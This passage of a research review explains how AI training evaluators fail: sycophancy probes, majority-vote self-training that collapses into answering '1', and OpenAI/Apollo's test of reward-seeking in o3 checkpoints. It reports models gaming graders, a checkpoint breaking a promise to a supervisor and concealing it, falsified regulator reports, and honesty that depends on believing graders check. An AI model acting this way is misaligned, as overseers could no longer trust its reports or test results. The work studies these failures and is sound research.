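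The probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer for Bob, while the model's output was wrong. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the model's truthful and untruthful conditions. In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and used them on Bob's hardest. The best kind scored 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would score 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about 75% of the difference.

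The results varied a lot between subjects. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the difference for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for school science questions. In later layers, probes sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead. This is consistent with the model working out the right answer first and then replacing it with Bob's, though the probes alone don't prove this order.

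A second method flagged unusual internal activity in the model, without trying to recover the answer. It learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions alone, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. It was probably detecting more than Bob's name, which appeared in every one of his questions, because it did noticeably worse on three subjects where the models behaved in much the same way for Alice and Bob.

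The main limitation of the experiment is that the quirky models had to give the right answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which required them to keep calculating it. A model whose evaluators always make the same mistake gets no reward for the right answer and might stop calculating it.

Burns and colleagues' student models provide some evidence on this, because they trained only on their teachers' labels. A linear probe on the original large model, fitted with correct answers, got 72% of test questions right. After the model trained on its weak teacher's labels, a new probe fitted the same way got 78%, which was more than the student's own answers got. Training the full model on correct answers reached 82%. So training on partly wrong labels made correct answers easier to extract from the model, even though the model didn't always give them. However, the researchers needed correct answers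 to fit the probe, and the teachers were right most of the time.

### Inside sycophantic models

A sycophantic model resembles a quirky model, except that it makes mistakes when a user holds a false belief rather than when Bob's name appears. But nobody designed the sycophantic model's mistakes, so researchers have to find out what it represents when it agrees with the user.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. To find the internal pattern for each behaviour, they averaged the model's activity over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. If this direction affects the behaviour, adding some of it while the model is running should make the behaviour more common, and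 subtracting it should make it rarer.

The three behaviours had different directions, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. The pattern held across several model families and sizes. This result is also consistent with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that disabling the weights behind factual sycophancy did not consistently reduce excessive praise.

If the model simply came to treat a user's false claim as true, its agreement with that claim should look much like its agreement with a true one. The separate directions suggest that the model still represents the two cases differently. That difference could reflect the correct answer, but it could also reflect how unusual the claim sounds or how uncertain the model is.

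Vennemeyer and colleagues' result seems to conflict with another of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's findings, that models became less willing to accept reliable corrections when the researchers made them less sycophantic. The two are compatible if genuine agreement is different from accepting a correction. A model can agree with a true claim because it already has the right answer, but it needs a correction when it doesn't. Reducing sycophancy could therefore preserve genuine agreement and still make a model less willing to accept corrections.

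Reading information from a model is easier than showing that the model uses it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used a probe to find a direction related to sycophancy, but changing the model along that direction had only a limited effect on its behaviour. In another study, Wang and colleagues traced sycophancy to particular layers by activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. If activity from a run without the user's opinion restores the correct answer, the opinion affects the answer at that point in the model. This doesn't show that the correct answer was still present in the run with the opinion, because the patch may have supplied it.

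A model that changes its answer after seeing the user's opinion hasn't necessarily overridden its original one. Atwell and colleagues point out that it may have treated the opinion as evidence and revised its estimate. A probe could help to distinguish the two cases if it worked as well as it did for Bob. If the model had overridden its answer, the probe would still read the original answer from the middle layers, and only the output would change. If the model had revised its estimate, the middle layers would change too. They would also change if the model had given the opinion far too much weight, so even a good probe couldn't show whether the revision was reasonable.

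## Models trained to agree with their own majority

A developer who has neither correct answers nor another model to supply labels can still train a model by using its own majority answers as labels. The model answers each problem many times, and its most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A reinforcement learning step makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model on the next problems.

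Suppose a model answers a maths problem 32 times. Thirteen answers are 12, ten are 15, and the other nine are all different. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, so answers of 12 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training compares each reward with the group's average, 13/32 or about 0.41, so it pushes the model towards the thirteen answers of 12 with a strength of 0.59 and away from the other nineteen with a strength of 0.41. Training on the correct answer would have done the same if 12 is right, but if 15 is right, the model has been pushed away from ten correct solutions.

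The method relies on votes being more accurate than single answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, its most common answer will nearly always be correct, so it can learn to give on the first attempt answers it could previously find only by voting. But unlike a bookmaker or a human rater, the vote is an evaluator that changes whenever the learner does.

### Early gains, then one answer for everything

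In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, to agree with its own majority answers. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers to each. They trained copies of the model this way on three sets of problems, trained other copies on the correct answers for comparison, and tested all the copies on other competition problems.

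Training on majority votes worked about as well as training on correct answers for two of the sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, and 919 from past papers of the AIME, an American school competition. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400–600 steps and then fell sharply. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training and reached 75% of the accuracy that correct answers eventually produced.

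The reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem and added scraps of unrelated text, such as the word "espionage". A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The first model collapsed on the MATH set too when training went beyond two passes through the problems.

If a share f of the answers to a problem match the majority, the average reward is f, whatever the right answer is. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 when all the answers agree. A model can earn this by solving every problem reliably or by answering "1" to every problem, which requires no mathematics. Similarly, in Morris and Shin's model, people whose payoff depends only on matching each other can all announce the public figure and ignore whatever else they know.

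Further training doesn't get the model out of this state either. Once all 32 answers agree, each receives exactly the group's average reward, so the vote no longer changes the model. The only remaining influence is a weak penalty for moving away from the original model.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that collapse also depends on a steady supply of new problems. When they trained the model on only the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, it settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. Those answers earned nearly the full reward, so training had little left to change. A shortcut that works on every problem is more valuable when there are thousands of them.

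They also tried collecting the original model's majority answers once and using them as labels throughout training. A model that always answers 1 then fails on every problem with a different stored label. Training stayed stable, and the results were comparable to those with changing labels, but stored labels don't improve as the model does.

Two other remedies also worked. One was to keep correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems and stop training when accuracy on those peaked, which happened at about the same step as on the other tests. The other was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model's votes agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and became about as accurate as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. Its reward soon reached about 0.9, so further agreement with itself could add little reward.

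### Why a wrong vote does little harm

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) ask why the method works when so many votes are wrong. In their main experiment, with Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the training problems. If each problem is considered in isolation, training on votes should only make the most common answer more common, even when that answer is wrong.

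But training also corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as one would expect from just drawing new samples. The model had not trained on any of these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

This is possible because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. In each step, the algorithm uses the answers to each problem to compute a small change to the parameters, called a gradient, and adds up the gradients from the whole batch, which was 256 problems here. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own problem. In the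 first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems that the model sometimes solved, and by the researchers' estimate the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

To describe the effect of wrong votes on a whole batch, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes, G_mv, with the update that correct answers would have produced, G_gold:

G_mv = (1 − β) × G_gold + E

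The voting update and the correct update each have a length and a direction. The shrinkage, β, is the share of the correct update that is missing from the voting update. The misdirection, E, is the part of the voting update at right angles to the correct one. Shrinkage slows learning, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns. After 20 steps, β was 0.02 and E was 0.24 times as long as the correct update, so the voting update contained 98% of the correct update and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

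### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions add up to an arrow about 10 long, because they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100. The same is true of label errors in a batch. If R is the length of the misdirection relative to the correct update, then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

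Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong label. The typical length of one problem's contribution to the correct update is s_g, and the typical length of the error from one wrong label is s_e. One ρ measures how similar the contributions are in direction across problems, and the other measures the same for the errors. Both range from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (the same direction).

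If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0, and R falls towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do have one, R can't fall below a floor, even in an enormous batch:

ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Suppose, for example, that 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the correct contributions, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Problems in the batch | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as aligned as the correct contributions |
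|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Related and unrelated errors are almost equally harmful in a small batch. In a large batch, unrelated errors nearly disappear, while related errors stay at the floor of 0.30.

Random errors are the simplest case because they only weaken the training signal, multiplying it by the factor J from *Checking the Checkers*. If a faulty checker randomly reverses 30% of the rewards for individual answers, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its length.

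A model may make the same mistake on a problem almost every time, so majority votes are not random in this sense. It only matters whether the model's mistakes on different problems have something in common. In the thousand-question example, 150 of the evaluator's mistakes did, because they all repeated the user's view.

### Measuring the direction of the errors

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for each answer, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers. They compared the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

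Even two updates based on correct answers differ if they come from different problems, and their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. To correct for this, the researchers split the problems into two halves and calculated

c = X / √(YZ)

where X compares voting on one half with correct answers on the other, Y compares correct answers with correct answers, and Z compares voting with voting. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. The estimates for the five models were all between 0.997 and 1.013, and none differed significantly from 1. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.)

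They then used Qwen3-1.7B-Base to compare different kinds of reward error. To create errors that followed a shared rule, they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | c |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 20% flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, 30% flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Correct answers, 10% flipped by a shared rule | 10% | 0.77 |
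| Correct answers, 20% flipped by a shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, 30% flipped by a shared rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen answer | 19% | 0.96 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| The model's own confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |

Random flips left the direction of the update unchanged, but the same number of errors from the shared rule turned it by about 39 degrees with 10% of the rewards flipped, 73 degrees with 20% and 97 degrees with 30%. At 97 degrees, the update no longer moves the model towards the correct answers. Majority voting produces a low share of wrong rewards partly because a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to most other wrong answers.

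The reward model's result is only slightly worse than the majority vote's and corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. But a larger batch wouldn't remove the difference, because a reward model that favours confident answers, for example, does so on every problem. A preference for agreeing with users, like the one OpenAI's April 2025 update strengthened, would be the same kind of shared error.

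These comparisons include only problems on which the model gave both right and wrong answers. When all its answers are wrong, training on correct answers has no effect, but voting still rewards whichever wrong answer is most common. Including these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base left c close to 1 but raised the misdirection in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The angle grew from about 22 to 28 degrees, so the main comparison leaves out some of the harm from wrong votes.

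### Equal steps do not make equal runs

Wilson and colleagues' result does not necessarily conflict with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, because it compares only the next update from a given state of the model and gives little evidence of where hundreds of such updates lead. Even in Wilson and colleagues' short experiment, training on correct answers ended ahead. After 20 steps, training on majority answers had raised the accuracy of single answers to 500 test problems by 23.7 percentage points, and training on correct answers had raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with correct answers. Training on majority answers thus produced 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote, which means it mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often.

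Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, so errors within a single batch are probably not the main cause. The errors in different steps had an average cosine of 0.03 with each other, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates and 0.001 for a random reward. This slight similarity made the errors accumulate a little faster than unrelated ones would, which may explain part of the gap.

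The experiment was also too short to show a collapse like the one on DAPO. It ran for 26 steps and used about 6,700 problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Still, the gap between the vote's reward and the model's true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the model was trained on votes, which was already a warning sign. The gap stayed at about 0.09 when the model was trained on correct answers.

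When a model starts to give the same answer to unrelated problems, its errors share a common direction and no longer cancel. Neither paper measured this change, but it could explain why votes that do little harm early in training lead to collapse later. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of only 16 problems. In the models Wilson and colleagues examined, the common direction of the correct updates became stronger than the noise only when batches reached about 37 to 66 problems.

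The papers also seem to disagree about stored labels. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the answers with the original model's majorities, which were right almost as often as the current model's (33% against 35%). The stored labels produced 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current labels. But a less efficient step can be safer over a long run, because the model can't change stored labels by changing its answers. Stored labels may therefore be better for long training on hard problems, while current labels may suit a short run that ends before a collapse.

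It is unclear how well these results carry over to other models. Wilson and colleagues trained only one, and Qwen models are known to improve even with some rewards unrelated to correctness.

### When the majority is wrong

Wrong votes seem to cause the eventual collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 models trained on their own majority answers improved briefly and then got much worse. The share of these pseudo-labels that were correct had been falling before the sharp decline. When the researchers excluded the problems with wrong pseudo-labels, training stayed stable. This separates the effect of the wrong labels from that of the training method, but it isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the correct answers.

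More votes help only if the model's most common answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an unlucky sample, in which the vote differs from the answer the model gives most often in the long run, from a long-run majority that is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of 31 answers is wrong about 13% of the time and a vote of 101 about 2%. If it is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The votes split about 60–40 on average in both cases, so voting statistics can't be used to tell them apart.

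They trained five small models on six sets of test questions without using the correct answers. Plain majority-vote training collapsed in three of the 30 combinations. Two of those were on the 2025 AIME, where the models had solved less than 1% of the problems before training. A method that rewards the model's own certainty collapsed in 11, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors in confidence rewards share a common direction. One majority-vote run did not count as a collapse even though the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

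Mathematics may be a favourable subject for this kind of training, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied models that answer questions about charts. They drew the same data in eight visual styles, so the right answer was known and the same in every style, and used the model's most common answer as the label. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers for 250 charts.

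They did this five times. On chart types the model had not trained on, its answers agreed with each other more after every run, but the majority answer became 10 to 27 percentage points less accurate. On some chart types the majority had been wrong from the start, and training made the model repeat those mistakes more consistently. The training was ordinary fine-tuning on labels, so there was no reward that the model could have increased by drifting towards a constant answer.

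Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement guarantees a correct majority. If the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of the wrong answers, a long-run majority with a share above 1/L must be correct. When the wrong answers are evenly split among three alternatives, L is 3, and agreement above one third is enough. When the model always makes the same mistake, L is 1, and even a unanimous answer may be wrong. Where the majorities were wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67–75%. Rewarding agreement can make wrong answers less varied, which lowers L and makes the same level of agreement less trustworthy.

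An earlier study by Kaya and colleagues found that similar training improved accuracy on nine benchmarks with natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban used artificial charts and fine-tuned only one model, so their result shows that this kind of training can fail badly, but not how often.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

An obvious safeguard is to ignore close votes. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a common training algorithm does the opposite. It divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share f of the answers match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a push of

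√((1 − f)/f)

The push on each rewarded answer is 0.5 at 80% agreement and 2 at 20%, so a rewarded answer has the most influence when the majority label is least reliable.

Their method accepts a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example with 32 answers, the answer 12 has 41% of the votes but leads the answer 15 by only nine points, so neither gets a positive label. The method still penalises rare answers that are unusually uncertain, judged by how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next words. It is often easier to tell that such an answer is wrong than to tell which answer is right.

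With 32 votes per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 16.8% for plain majority voting. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems. Over five benchmarks, the average rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but most of the gain came from one, Minerva, where plain voting became unstable. Without Minerva, the gain is about three points.

The penalties seem essential. When Yan and colleagues removed them, a smaller model's AIME score dropped from 8.4% to 1.2%, lower than before training. Abstaining too often can also hurt. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same small model did worse than with plain voting. Its correct answers often differed in form or rounding, which split the vote, so too few earned a reward.

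*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes the gentler alternative of making smaller updates when the vote is close. Wang and colleagues report that this and some related changes matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 settings. The 24 include two in which every method collapsed.

Neither safeguard can detect a wrong answer that has a large majority. If 28 of the 32 answers had been 12 and the right answer was 15, both methods would have treated 12 as correct.

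### Outside checks and a few true labels

Catching a confident mistake requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn the reasoning behind each answer into a short program. If the program's output matched the answer, that answer counted as more than one vote. Suppose six of the ten "15" answers pass this check, none of the thirteen "12" answers do, and a verified answer counts three times. Then 15 wins by 22 votes to 13.

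The checks helped most on hard problems, where wrong majorities were also more common. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8% with the checks, while its score on the easier MATH problems rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. All five models Liao and colleagues tested improved on average, usually by two to three points. The method only works for problems a program can check, and it can fail if the program repeats a mistake in the reasoning.

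Developers can also pay for some correct answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues found that the choice of problems to label matters a lot. For each problem, they measured the distance between the pushes its answers get from the pseudo-label and the pushes they would get from a correct label. If the pseudo-label is right, the distance is zero. In the example with 32 answers, where the majority answer is 12 and the right answer is 15, it is about 10. If none of the 32 answers is right, it is only about 5.7, because a correct label can remove the false reward but has no correct answer to reinforce.

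Correcting the labels with the largest distances worked best. When the researchers used the same labeling budget on randomly chosen problems, training still collapsed. Calculating the distance requires the correct answer, so their practical method predicts the distance from the spread of the votes, the lengths of the answers and the model's internal activity. The method obtains correct answers for the problems where they are likely to matter most, keeps the pseudo-labels that look reliable and drops the remaining problems.

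With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this method did consistently better than majority voting on mathematics and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with correct answers for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues' early stopping needed correct answers for only 1%, but it used them to decide when to stop training and did not correct the wrong labels.

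## OpenAI's o3 and beliefs about what the grader rewards

A model that answers 1 to every problem gets full reward from its own majority vote without any beliefs about the vote. A model could also track its evaluator deliberately, by forming a belief about what earns a high score and acting on it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for this in unfinished versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

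Developers can't identify such a model from its high scores as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The researchers mention a simpler case, a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent had learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, rather than to seek the coin, and this became apparent only when the coin was somewhere else. The researchers couldn't move a model's grader as they could a coin, so they changed what the model believed about the grader.

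### Changing the model's beliefs

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these sometimes mention a grader. On tests designed to bring this out, two versions of o3 mentioned one in 30–32% of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief that it doesn't write down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does next. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how differently a model would behave if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

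Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the easiest way to change the belief, but the stated preference has to be false and is often implausible, so a capable model might not believe it. The model might also recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. It therefore passed a test for reward-seeking even though it was seeking reward.

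The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each false claim (blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers), all set in a world where the claim is true. The model under test then trained on these documents the same way it had originally trained on web pages. The documents describe only what someone prefers or rewards, not what AI models do, because a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

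The claims concerned three style choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a single compact expression) or a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to handle an error gracefully or stop the program. In each case neither option is more correct, so a model has little reason to change its style except that someone prefers the alternative.

The documents attributed these preferences to four authorities: the automated grader in OpenAI's training, people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. European Union law was a control that should matter little to a model writing code, and the documents about it described a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act.

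### Why one belief is not enough

In early trials, the researchers changed the belief about one authority at a time. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them. Models in the trials did make such inferences. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

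To prevent this, they put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, so it can't be writing comprehensions to please the users. A second copy trains on the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions.

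If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that uses comprehensions out of habit, regardless of anyone's preferences, might use them 70% of the time in both cases. Its first copy would look like a reward-seeker, but its gap would be zero. Comparing the two copies therefore removes the effect of the model's existing habits, along with any general effect of reading thousands of documents about comprehensions. If the model followed users' preferences instead of the grader's, the gap would be negative.

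A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much, so Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds (the gap in the example above is 1.25). They also gave the two authorities equal amounts of text and described both in similar terms.

### Models with a known aim

To check their new test against known answers, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with one version trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when its documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences between comprehensions and loops.

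The test did less well with the version that pleased users, which sided slightly with the grader over users on three other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version itself, not the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing habit was the weakest of the three. The version had still moved towards users compared with the original. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the sign of a single gap, and the main results are about such changes.

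### Four stages of one training run

The researchers had four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable. The checkpoints had no safety training, and none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three matters of style and two directions.

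The copies then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these also presented an ethical choice, such as whether to disable a system that monitors the model, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

Averaged over the 14, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. It changed much less in pairs without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority, those pairs should have changed more too. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints recalled the documents more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither this nor several other explanations could account for the trend.

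The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and on a set in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. It was weaker on programming exercises in a more realistic setting and on coding tasks that came with a moral dilemma, and for some pairs the gap may have shrunk slightly. The researchers don't know why, though it may be because the models recalled the documents less often in those tasks.

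The statistical evidence for the average trend is very strong, but its strength comes from the number of answers, about 300 from each copy on each set of tasks. Each combination had only one copy, so the evidence doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. An accident is less likely, though, because the results agreed across three unrelated matters of style.

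### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The model then gets a coding task and has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular tool. It can keep its promise or break it to finish the task.

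| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint, so it was not simply more dishonest. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke the promise without telling the user.

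Both sets of documents also had an effect unrelated to the conflict. They made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more salient. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the fine-tuning, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Because the documents had this separate effect, the individual percentages are a poor guide to how often o3 would lie in ordinary use.

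The difference between the checkpoints appeared again in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. But both tests used only one pair, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. Without a pair that leaves out the grader, they can't rule out general obedience as convincingly as the tests of coding style can.

If a model is honest because it believes that graders check for honesty, a good result on an honesty test is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody checks. Training it to be more honest may not solve the problem, because the model might only learn that graders check for honesty in more situations than it had thought. Højmark and colleagues point to their earlier work, in which training a model not to deceive carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

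### After training that rewards exploits

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues used two models they had played no part in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks with exploitable graders, and both had learned to exploit them. A model could learn one exploit as a fixed habit without generally trying to do what graders reward. In that case, documents about comprehensions should affect it no more than they affect the original model.

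The documents affected the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its graders much more than the original. On the short Python tasks, the average gap towards the grader in the choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 points for the original and 86 points for the version that had learned to exploit its graders. The documents mentioned none of the exploits, so the training seems to have produced a wider tendency to do what graders reward.

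The gap for the second model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, grew less, from 2 points to 15. This matches the impression among Redwood's staff that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents were also all about OpenAI, whose leadership may have little relevance to a model from another company. The gaps mostly grew on the other sets of tasks too, but Kimi's results on the promise task were small or negative and very uncertain.

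### What a gap leaves open

Comparing the two authorities works only if the model remembers what both prefer. In another published transcript, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that the grader rewards single quotes but not that the leadership prefers double quotes. A model might then follow the grader because that is the only preference it recalls. This transcript suggests reward-seeking, because the model reasoned about writing code that would score well. But Højmark and colleagues report that models often failed to recall the documents in some tasks, and recalling one authority more often than the other would affect the gap.

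A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a zero with a new model could mean that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. The test also compares only the authorities in the documents, and something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than any of them.

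Most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from one training run of one model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a wider investigation, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control.

### Reward without a reward-seeker

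Training a model on rewards doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. Turner argued this in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI system that earns reward for picking up rubbish. Training might strengthen a simple pattern that runs the grabbing routine whenever the rubbish detector is active near the centre of view. This pattern reliably earns reward without referring to it.

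The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever led to a high score. This works even if the model has no information that a score exists. Similarly, a farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk will get cows that give more milk, even if the cows don't know what the farmer is selecting for.

For reward to become the model's aim, the model has to think about reward, and those thoughts have to lead to actions that score better than the ones it would have taken otherwise. An agent that moves around a maze may never think about reward. A language model can do so from the start because it has read about reinforcement learning, graders and tests, but having these thoughts doesn't by itself improve its score.

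Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's distinction. They define a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents a grader or other oversight and its beliefs about that oversight guide its behaviour. A sycophantic model that agrees with everyone out of habit doesn't meet this definition, even though it has a grader's mistakes built into it. The human simulator in the vault example would come closer, because it works out what a person would conclude.

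The belief test can distinguish these cases, but a score can't. If o3 had only acquired habits that happened to score well, a document about the grader's taste in quotation marks should have had no more effect than one about a user's taste. There is also some evidence from another model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that weakening this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

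None of this shows that reward is a model's final goal. A model might seek high scores as an end in themselves, or to avoid changes that it expects a low score to cause. Models with either motive would behave the same way in the belief test, and their behavior might differ only once the grader had no more power over them. A model may also reason about graders in coding tasks, which resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

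### How a behaviour spreads during training

Whether thoughts about the grader become common depends on how often the model has them at the start and how much they improve its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the two in a formula for a widely used training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. If a share π of the answers show some behaviour, and L is that share in log-odds, then

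dL/dt ≈ 2 × k × g × π × (1 − π)

Here g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and k is a constant that depends on how the developers train. The report found that this predicted the spread of behaviours more accurately than their starting frequency alone did.

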